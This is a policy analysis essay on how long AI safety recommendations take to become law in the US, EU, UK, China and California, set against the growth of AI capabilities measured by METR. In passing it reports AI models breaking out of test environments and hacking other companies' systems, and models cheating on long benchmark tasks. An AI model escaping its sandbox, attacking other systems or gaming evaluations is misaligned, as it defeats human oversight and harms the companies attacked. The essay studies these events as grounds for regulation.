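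Legislators who did want to act disagreed about the remedy:

- Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for risks such as loss of control.
- Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran wanted a compulsory "kill switch" and a power for the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns.
- A draft from Senate negotiators would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

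The break-in didn't settle which of them was right, because the UN panel gave two possible explanations for it, poor cybersecurity or a flaw in training, and these call for different laws. The argument over state laws was older and probably hurt the chances of legislation more. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard, while many Republicans' main reason to legislate at all was to set a single national rule.

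Two senators asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once unless a senator objects. On 16 September, the Republican John Kennedy asked for it on his AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*). On 29 September, the Democrat Mark Warner asked for it on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

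Senators often make such requests expecting to fail, to put an opponent on record, so the two objections don't show how a full vote would have gone. Cruz was also negotiating his own bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But on the morning of Warner's attempt, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that those talks were at a standstill and that the committee would do nothing before the election. Two weeks earlier, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had already reported that time to act before the midterms had essentially run out.

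Voluntary measures may have relieved some of the pressure to legislate, because a senator who didn't want a statute could now point to an alternative, however weak. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Lau and colleagues. The companies signed their accord with Trump on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill.

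Congress can act quickly after a shock. In 2022 it passed its first major gun safety law in decades about a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Solender lists that law among three bipartisan successes that followed crises, though the other two, on infrastructure and semiconductors, owed less to any single event. Leaders in both parties wanted a deal on guns, and Congress had argued over the subject for years, so legislators knew what each side could accept. AI legislation had neither advantage in September 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face also killed nobody, and few voters had heard of the company. By early December, less than five months had passed since the break-in, so it is too early to say that it will never lead to a law.

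### Three bills after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In the weeks after the election, legislators published the three most serious frontier AI bills so far. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

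| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators placed inside companies |
| Main control | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval needed before release | Government safety standards, and liability for harm that models do to third parties |
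| Republican sponsor | None formally | None | Maloy |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a large change from the July version of the FRONTIER Act, and it addresses the objection Bullock raised that same month. It also addresses the objection of many Democrats, whose votes Trahan needed more after the election than before it, so the change can't be credited to Bullock's analysis alone. The change has so far kept Obernolte, who introduced the original bill, from formally joining the new one, although Trahan says they are still talking.

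It's hard to trace the other bills to particular research. Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wrote in September that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Anthropic's chief executive had committed his company to something similar the day before. The SAFE AI Act now includes a stricter version, with government staff as the evaluators. The act's draft text came out on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, 81 days after Anthropic's commitment. If the idea came from Anthropic, the company got a proposal into a bill faster than think tanks usually do, though the bill is still a draft.

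The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act cite the summer's incidents as a reason for acting. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer adds that the sponsors are still seeking advice from experts and safety leaders. The break-in has influenced what legislators propose but has not yet produced a statute.

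The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with AI systems that help to build their successors. It would let the federal testing centre require a developer to limit how fast its models gain capabilities and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

Most of the bill's measures would start only 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it on the first day of the new session and the president signed it that week, they would begin in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this a very long wait given the pace of AI, and consider it the bill's biggest problem. However, the delay would give the government time to write safety standards and hire people able to judge frontier models, and the EU has already had problems with a law whose start date arrived before its standards. The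 bill partly makes up for the wait by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model almost immediately. A shorter delay for the simplest duties, such as incident reporting, would be easy to defend, since California's began three months after the governor signed them.

Because of the midterms, Johnson will no longer control the House floor from January, and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, so the December texts are mostly starting points for negotiation in the new Congress. The Senate's 60-vote requirement remains, as does Trump's veto, which only two thirds of both houses can override. The three bills have one Republican supporter so far and would need many more to become law over his objection.

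Lieu has also suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI in the new House. It could give legislators a place to settle their differences, but it could also spend a year on hearings and produce another report, so critics of the 2023 forums would have reason to be suspicious.

### Britain's promised bill

Britain's government faces no 60-vote rule and no presidential veto. Labour won a large majority in July 2024 after promising in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech on 17 July, which set out its plans for the coming session, the government repeated the idea in cautious terms. It would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and the official list of bills didn't include one on AI.

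That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the law would come in 2025. It would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the government's AI Safety Institute independence from ministers. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay close to the new Trump administration, which opposed such rules. By June Kyle was planning a broader bill for a later session that would also cover AI companies' use of copyrighted work. This brought the music and publishing industries into the argument, after they had just fought the government over copyright for months in the House of Lords. More than 28 months after the King's Speech, Britain still has no statute on frontier AI.

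In July 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, published *Regulating AI in the UK*, which made 18 recommendations to the UK government, including a duty on developers of large general-purpose models to report to the government. The institute's survey with the Alan Turing Institute, published in 2025, found that 72% of the British public would be more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it. Few people vote on the subject, and public opinion doesn't seem to have made ministers act faster.

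In June 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, proposed a narrower measure, a central system for reporting AI incidents in Britain. News outlets had reported more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, but Britain had no such system, so ministers might first learn of a serious failure from the news. The Centre asked the government to start with incidents in its own use of AI, find the gaps between existing regulators, and then pilot a wider system. Much of this did not require legislation. Three US states have since enacted incident reporting laws for frontier models.

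The Tony Blair Institute, whose largest donor is Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, wanted a lighter approach and warned against legislating ahead of the science. In June 2023 it had recommended a national laboratory called Sentinel to study and test advanced AI. Less than five months later, the Conservative government launched the AI Safety Institute to do much of that work. A government taskforce with £100 million already existed when the proposal came out, so the think tank's influence is uncertain. Ministers could create the institute without a vote in Parliament, but without legislation no company had a legal duty to let it test a model.

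In January 2025, by contrast, the Labour government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* and agreed the same day to take forward all 50 of its recommendations. The investor Matt Clifford wrote the plan, which recommended ways to build data centres and get more people to use AI.

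## How long enactment took across the cases, and why

Britain accepted all 50 recommendations in Matt Clifford's AI plan on the day it published them, but a government can accept advice without enacting any of it. Seventeen recommendations from the American, European, Chinese, British and UN cases are specific enough to check against a legal text. Seven of these have not been enacted, and the table shows how many complete months each had waited by 5 December 2026.

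| Recommendation | Published | Enacted | Main duties begin | Months to enactment | Months from enactment to effect | How closely the rule followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US security commission: new reporting line for the Pentagon's AI centre | Mar 2020 | Jan 2021 | By Apr 2021 | 9 | 3 at most | Closely |
| US security commission: steering committee on new technology | Mar 2020 | Jan 2021 | None | 9 | – | Similar wording, but optional |
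| US security commission: national AI research resource | Mar 2020 | Not yet | – | 80 so far | – | Congress ordered only a study |
| US security commission: $32 billion a year for civilian AI research | Mar 2021 | Not yet | – | 69 so far | – | Far less money |
| EU expert group: seven requirements for trustworthy AI | Apr 2019 | Jun 2024 | Dec 2027 | 62 | 42 | Fairly closely, for high-risk systems |
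| EU expert group: ban on social scoring | Jun 2019 | Jun 2024 | Feb 2025 | 60 | 8 | Closely |
| The Future Society: tiers of duties for general-purpose models | Sep 2023 | Jun 2024 | Aug 2025 | 9 | 14 | Broadly |
| California working group: disclosure and incident reports | Mar 2025 | Sep 2025 | Jan 2026 | 6 | 3 | Closely, with cuts |
| California working group: independent assessment | Mar 2025 | Not yet in California | – | 20 so far | – | Illinois requires audits from 2028 |
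| CSET: deny China chipmaking tools | Jan 2021 | Oct 2022 | Oct 2022 | 21 | Under 1 | Closely |
| RAND: report training runs above 10^26 operations | Jun 2023 | Oct 2023 | Jan 2024 | 4 | 3 | Closely, until Trump revoked it |
| Liu Deliang: registry of algorithms in China | 2016 | Dec 2021 | Mar 2022 | 60 or more | 2 | Similar idea, uncertain link |
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences: permits for risky AI | Aug 2023 | Not yet | – | 39 so far | – | – |
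| UN advisory body: scientific panel | Sep 2024 | Aug 2025 | None for developers | 11 | – | Closely |
| UN advisory body: global fund for AI | Sep 2024 | Not yet | – | 26 so far | – | Governments asked only for options |
| Ada Lovelace Institute: UK developers report to government | Jul 2023 | Not yet | – | 40 so far | – | – |
| Center for AI Policy: US permits for the riskiest AI | Apr 2024 | Not yet | – | 31 so far | – | – |

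The ten recommendations that became rules took a median of 10 months, but this figure excludes the seven still waiting. Including those seven, each counted at the time it has waited so far, raises the median to 26 months. The true median for all seventeen can't be lower than that, because the unfinished waits can only get longer.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier method, which calculates at each death what share of the patients still being followed has died, then combines those shares. Applied to enactments instead of deaths, it gives a median of 60 months for these cases, much longer than the 10 months found when recommendations that haven't been enacted are left out. The 60-month figure isn't a forecast for the next think tank report, because the sample is small, several recommendations come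 from the same body, and the cases weren't chosen at random.

Seven recommendations became rules within 21 months, but no others did until 60 months had passed. Advice seems either to get into a bill or reach a willing official fairly soon, or to take years to do so.

Three of the six rules enacted within a year are also weaker than they look: one created an optional committee, one created a UN panel with no authority over developers, and one lasted less than 15 months. The two European rules, which took longer, followed the advice fairly closely.

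The time from enactment to effect depends mostly on who wrote the rule. American and Chinese agencies put their rules into force within about three months. The EU allowed 8 months for a ban, which requires companies only to stop doing something, and 42 months for the duties on high-risk AI systems, which need technical standards that mostly don't exist yet.

### What wider measurements add

Few people have measured these delays across many laws. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, examined 684 federal AI documents, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. It mainly covers which risks and industries the documents address, but it also reports that several enacted measures took more than a year from proposal to enactment, including one that took 664 days.

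That measure was a fellowship programme for flood research, which mentions AI as a possible topic. Hung and colleagues' other examples are a law to train government purchasing staff in AI, which took 445 days, and a section on changes to systems and processes in an anti-trafficking law, which took 435. None of the three places a duty on an AI developer, so 664 days shouldn't be taken as the time Congress needs to regulate AI. The count also starts when a member introduces the bill, so it leaves out the time spent persuading that member. They give no average, so we can't tell from these examples how long a typical measure takes.

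A 2026 analysis measured the delay from the technical breakthrough instead, using six milestones in language models, self-driving cars and protein prediction. For each one, it recorded when the United States, Britain, the EU and China first acknowledged the new capability in an official document, and when a binding rule first took effect. The median time from breakthrough to binding rule was 10.2 months in China and between 32 and 62 months in the EU. Britain and the United States had no median, because too few of the milestones had a binding rule there by the end of 2025.

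These figures are shaky. Elsewhere, the same analysis gives China's median as 31 months and the EU's as at least 62, apparently after merging related milestones, without explaining how. Six milestones are too few if grouping them differently can triple the answer. The method also counts some rules more than once. China's generative AI measures count as a response to both ChatGPT, released 8.5 months before they took effect, and GPT-4, released 5 months before, so China appears to have responded faster to GPT-4 only because GPT-4 came out later. The ranking is still believable, since China also regulated chatbots faster than the EU did.

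These cases can be checked against the base rate for all bills in Congress, most of which fail long before they reach the president. In 2021–2022 the Senate passed 490 bills, compared with 5,428 that senators introduced, according to Brookings (2024). The Congress of 2023–2024 completed 275 of the 19,315 measures its members introduced, or 1.4%, according to LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) found that this Congress had the fewest bills signed into law since at least the 1980s. The next Congress had completed 101 of 16,767 measures by June 2026, according to LegiScan.

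The 1.4% success rate slightly understates how often Congress enacts serious proposals, because members introduce many bills just to make a point and leaders fold others into large acts that count only once. Still, an adviser's idea that needs its own act of Congress will probably fail. In August 2026, the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list kept by the law firm Steptoe, listed one enacted law, the Take It Down Act on intimate images.

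AI bills are more likely to pass at the state level than at the federal level. Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* found that 15.5% of state bills on AI transparency and trust had passed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 25 federal AI laws in the decade to 2025 and 150 state ones in 2025 alone. States had added more than 100 by 1 July 2026, according to Babwah Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Only three states have passed laws on frontier models, though, so most of these laws cover other subjects, such as companion chatbots and deepfakes.

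Official commissions also do better than the average bill. When a government creates a commission without a disaster to prompt it, about 31% of the commission's recommendations are eventually adopted in full, according to FDD (2020), a Washington think tank. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to study defense against cyberattacks, reported in March 2020. By December, Congress was about to pass 25 of its 52 legislative proposals (48%) in the annual defense bill. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, since the 52 include only proposals that Congress itself could enact. The AI commission's best results came from the same bill, over the same nine months.

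### The 17-year gap in health research

Health researchers have long complained about slow uptake, and they often say that research takes 17 years to reach medical practice. The number comes from a 2000 paper by Balas and Boren. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) re-examined that paper in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?* and found that 17 years was an average of earlier studies that defined "practice" in different ways. Balas and Boren themselves estimated that a new finding took 15.6 years to reach half of its possible use. The evidence took 6.3 years to get into reviews and textbooks, and clinicians took another 9.3 to adopt it. They calculated the total from an average growth in use of 3.2% a year (50 divided by 3.2 is about 15.6).

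Thomson and colleagues object that the figure is 25 years old and hides large differences between specialties. Hong Kong data support the second point. Research Impact Canada's *17 years from research to impact* gives an average of 14 years for health research there, ranging from 11 for Chinese medicine to 19 for dentistry. Thomson and colleagues' more basic objection is that nobody has established how fast adoption should be. They cite the use of ivermectin, an unproven treatment, during the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of moving too fast.

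Comparing AI policy's 10 months with medicine's 17 years makes AI policy look faster than it is. A medical finding counts as adopted when clinicians are using it, while an AI recommendation counts as enacted when a governor signs a bill, even if no company has changed anything. A fairer comparison would run at least until the duties begin, which for the EU's high-risk rules is 104 months, or nearly nine years.

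### Seven explanations for speed

It helps if someone in power asked for the advice. NSCAI wrote in its final report that members of Congress and their staff had worked closely with it, and Governor Newsom signed a bill that drew on the report he had requested. But the European Commission also appointed its own expert group, and the ban on social scoring still took five years. The difference may be how much the requester can do alone. Newsom only had to sign a bill the legislature had already passed, whereas the European Commission needed Parliament and the Council to agree on a new law.

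Supplying bill text helped the US commission but not the Center for AI Policy, whose full bill nobody in Congress took up. Congress rarely fails to pass a bill because it lacks lawyers to draft one, so the lack of ready text probably explains delays of weeks or months, not years.

Attaching a provision to a *must-pass bill* matters more. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release has happened through the annual defense bill. The latest one runs to 1,259 pages, and few members of Congress would vote against it because of one AI section. But a provision can still be removed from a large bill before it passes. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation put it into a major spending bill, and the Senate removed it on 1 July.

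#### Existing powers, and Italy's action against ChatGPT

The quickest government response to ChatGPT came from a regulator that didn't need a new law. On 20 March 2023, less than four months after the chatbot's release, a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy until further notice. According to DataGuidance's *Italy* (2023), it used its existing power to limit data processing under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy.

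Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out what OpenAI had to do to get the order lifted. The company had to tell people how it used their data, ask new users their age, let people object to the use of their data in training, and run an information campaign on radio, on television and in newspapers. The service was back on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision it published in December 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026). The court decided that Italy had no right to judge the company, and did not find OpenAI innocent, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). PPC Land describes the fine as the only one ever imposed under the GDPR over the launch of a generative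 AI product.

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, issued its order 120 days after ChatGPT's release, using the GDPR, which the EU had adopted in 2016. The case shows how fast a regulator can act under an existing law. It doesn't show how long advice takes to become policy, because the Garante acted on its own investigation and enacted nothing. The order could also address only what the GDPR covers, such as whether a chatbot uses personal data lawfully, and not whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

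Governments use their existing legal powers only when officials want to. The US Commerce Department already had most of the legal tools for its chip controls when CSET published its proposals in January 2021, but it still took 21 months to act. Governments can also quickly withdraw rules made under existing powers, as the US did in 2025 with Biden's executive order and the AI Diffusion Rule.

#### Reused text, shocks and modest demands

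New York and Illinois both benefited from reusing another state's text, and China's regulator reused large parts of its own earlier rules for generative AI. Congress could have copied from the same state laws in 2026 but passed nothing, because the parties were mostly arguing about whether to override the states. Copying definitions could not settle that disagreement.

A shock can also speed up enactment. ChatGPT's release led China to write new rules within eight months and the EU to add a chapter to a bill it had been discussing since 2021. The break-in at Hugging Face was a more direct warning about safety, yet Congress has enacted nothing in response. One difference is that hundreds of millions of people could try ChatGPT themselves. Another is that China and the EU had something suitable to amend or build on, while Congress had several rival bills and no agreement on which to use.

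The last explanation is that *modest demands* pass sooner. The US commission's March 2020 memo offers something close to a controlled comparison, because three of its proposals had the same client, went to Congress at the same time and were handled in the same must-pass bill. Congress passed the cheap new reporting line nearly intact, made the steering committee optional and reduced the expensive research resource to a study. The size of the request can explain these different outcomes, but the factors the proposals shared can't.

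A year later, the commission's executive director told Defense Daily that he hoped agencies would carry out "some of the low-hanging fruit recommendations" within six months. He was looking to the White House and Congress for the "big moves".

The same pattern appears outside Washington. Texas passed its Responsible AI Governance Act in 2025 only after legislators removed most of the duties on private companies, according to Stanford HAI. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in May 2024, but a year later it postponed the main compliance dates to mid-2026 while legislators considered revisions. As in the EU, an ambitious rule can be delayed after it passes.

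Governments also seem to find it easiest to write detailed rules for themselves. Hung and colleagues looked at the federal documents that mention each sector and calculated the share that describe in any detail how to govern AI there. The share was about 68% for public administration and national security, and below 45% for every other sector, including finance and health care.

A measure's modesty only partly explains how quickly it was enacted. The 2022 chip controls were among the most ambitious rules in the table, yet they took far less time than the long-delayed ones. Meanwhile, Britain has gone 40 months without enacting a simple requirement that developers report to the government.

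Seventeen cases are too few to separate seven explanations properly, especially since several tend to apply at once in the fast cases. Based on the evidence, I would put the most weight on two. Advice moves fast when someone who can decide nearly alone already wants to act, and when acting on it doesn't require them to give up much.

### How to trace influence

All of these times rest on the assumption that the advice contributed to the rule. The most transparent way to check this is to compare the texts. The National Security Archive's *Cyberspace Solarium Recommendations in FY21 National Defense Authorization Act* matches the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's recommendations to sections of the statute, with page numbers for both so that readers can check each match. One recommendation became seven separate sections.

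A table of matches can't show whether two matching texts both borrowed from a third, and it misses advice that drafters adopted in their own words or heard over the phone. It can also make a weak rule look like a success, as it would with the AI commission's optional steering committee.

Interviews can uncover some of what the documents leave out. Sheehan needed them to learn that a magazine article about delivery drivers led China to protect workers from scheduling algorithms, and Klöver and Fanta needed them to reconstruct the European argument over red lines. But people who gave advice tend to remember it as important, and people who lost an argument are often the most willing to talk about it. A researcher who interviews only ministers and think tank directors will also miss most of how civil servants work and what motivates them. Damien King, the Jamaican think tank director, said at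 a conference covered by On Think Tanks that ministers come and go while civil servants stay, and often decide whether a policy advances. He recommends studying these officials systematically, through "bureaucratic ethnography".

Citations and public thanks are the easiest evidence to collect. When the House debated the fiscal 2021 defense bill, one member said that it carried out proposals from "a defense policy board led by Eric Schmidt and Bob Work" (Congressional Record, 2020). Schmidt and Work led the AI commission, which wasn't a defense policy board, so a search of the record for the commission's name would miss this tribute. Politicians also cite experts to justify decisions they had already made. Newsom's praise for his working group is good evidence that the report was useful to him, but weaker evidence that it changed his mind. In China, experts often advise in private, so there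 may be no public record of their advice.

Stanford HAI found that the number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. Over roughly the same period, industry's share of witnesses grew from 13% to 37%, while universities' share fell from 26% to 15%. These figures measure access, but a witness can testify without changing any votes.

Even if all these methods give the same result, they show only that the advice reached the people who wrote the rule. To tell whether it made a difference, we would need to know what those people would have done without it. The closest we can get is to compare them with a similar government that acted without the same advice, as New York's legislature more or less did in 2025, but such comparisons are rare.

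The speakers at the think tank conference proposed replacing enactment as the main test with measures such as trust, relationships and changes in public debate. Enactment can miss real influence, such as when a body trains good officials or stops a bad law. But almost any think tank can claim to have built trust or shifted a debate, and such claims would be very hard to disprove.

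## How enactment times compare with the growth of AI capabilities

Enactment times in these cases range from four months to more than five years. How much a delay matters depends partly on how far AI advances during it. The best-known measure of this progress is the *time horizon* used by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task.

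To estimate a model's time horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that shows the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, but a model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

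METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 320 minutes. It also found that growth had sped up. The horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days when measured from 2023 and 89 days when measured from 2024.

By May 2026 the best models had exceeded what the test could reliably measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results that month, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating also inflates the results for long tasks. On tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs first scored as successes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

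In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the test (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse where success depends on judgment. For one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

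### Growth during a delay

If the time horizon doubles every D days, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during a delay of L days. The calculation below applies this to three delays between recommendation and enactment, using METR's doubling time for each period.

| Case | Delay (L) | Doubling time (D) | Doublings (L/D) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US security commission's new reporting line, 2020–2021 | 274 days | 196 days | 1.4 | 2.6-fold |
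| EU ban on social scoring, 2019–2024 | 1,814 days | 196 days | 9.3 | About 600-fold |
| California's SB 53, from the draft report, 2025 | 195 days | 89 days | 2.2 | 4.6-fold |

California enacted its policy faster than Congress did, but AI capabilities grew more while California was working than while Congress was. A legislature that takes as long to enact policy as it did five years ago now falls further behind AI capabilities than it did then.

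METR's measurements allow a rough check on the California figure of 4.6-fold growth. When the working group published its draft, the best model on the updated test was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of 60 minutes. By the time Governor Newsom signed the law, the best model was GPT-5, at 214 minutes. That is 3.6-fold growth, reasonably close to the California figure.

The figure for social scoring is much less certain, because small errors in the doubling time compound over five years. METR's confidence interval for the 2019–2025 doubling time is 162 to 223 days, which implies growth of between about 280-fold and 2,350-fold. Rounding also affects the result. METR rounds 196 days to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. Over the 39 months the AI Act took from proposal to entry into force, the horizon would have grown about 48-fold with a doubling time of seven months and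 69-fold with one of 196 days.

Time horizons are also an imperfect measure of capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human completion times affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon.

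Growth looks much less dramatic on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, which supports METR's finding of an acceleration. But the index rises in a straight line, by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. AI gained only seven or eight points while California prepared SB 53, when the best models scored around 150. Neither scale is the true one, so a claim that AI became "48 times better" during a negotiation means little if the measure isn't given.

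Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside their companies. For the best models in September 2026, one projection gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal estimate works out to about 12 minutes and Google's to about nine. The gap shrinks when Naam compares the same models, but the projections are still 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a strong reason not to treat the time horizon as the length of job an office could hand over to AI.

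The risk from a model depends on its abilities, who can use it, what safeguards surround it and what goals it has picked up in training, so even a perfect measure of ability wouldn't measure risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

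The harm from a delay also depends on what the rule covers. A government can score its citizens with ordinary software, so a 600-fold increase in time horizon barely changed the case for banning the practice. The increase matters much more for rules on hacking. Legislators who drafted such a rule when models could handle only a few minutes of programming would probably not have planned for a thousand agents breaking into another company's systems.

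### Signs of further acceleration

The doubling times above may be out of date for at least one developer. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

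METR's rough estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The central figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

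Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress that October, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to the news site Decrypt. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The two labs may really differ, or they may be measuring different things.

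If the doubling time halves, a given delay contains twice as many doublings, which squares the growth. A delay as long as California's would then bring 21-fold growth instead of 4.6-fold. METR's finding about Anthropic comes from a version of Epoch's index, so it doesn't show that the time horizon's doubling time has halved, but legislators can't safely assume that capabilities will grow at the same rate over the next two years as over the last two.

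### Frontier models below the threshold

The parts of a law that age worst are usually the numbers that decide who has a duty.

Jason Matheny suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations in June 2023, and California and New York later put it in their frontier AI laws. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year fell below the threshold. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心. Kaplan said this was because better algorithms now contribute more to progress than larger training runs.

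SB 53 counts the operations in a model's original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Including reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, was sensible because it is the source of many recent gains. But counting it doesn't bring these Claude models back under the law because, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's figures already include it.

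The statute applies the threshold twice, once to companies and once to models. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a single model using more than 10^26 operations, and the main duties apply only if it also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those duties mostly concern its frontier models, which are the ones above the same threshold. The developer must cover them in its published safety framework, publish a report when it releases a new one, and tell the state about critical incidents involving them. A model trained with half the threshold would need neither a release report nor an incident report, even if it were the most capable in the world.

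Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer. A reply to backslashN points out that "most" allows for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to exceed the threshold. But Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in one training run. That developer would have no duties under SB 53's frontier rules, whatever its revenue, because the revenue test only applies to companies that have already passed the compute test.

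Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since labs use huge amounts of it to run experiments and generate training data. SB 53's definition mentions neither use. A recital in the EU's AI Act does count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The Act's lower threshold of 10^25 operations should also still cover many models that California's misses, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds.

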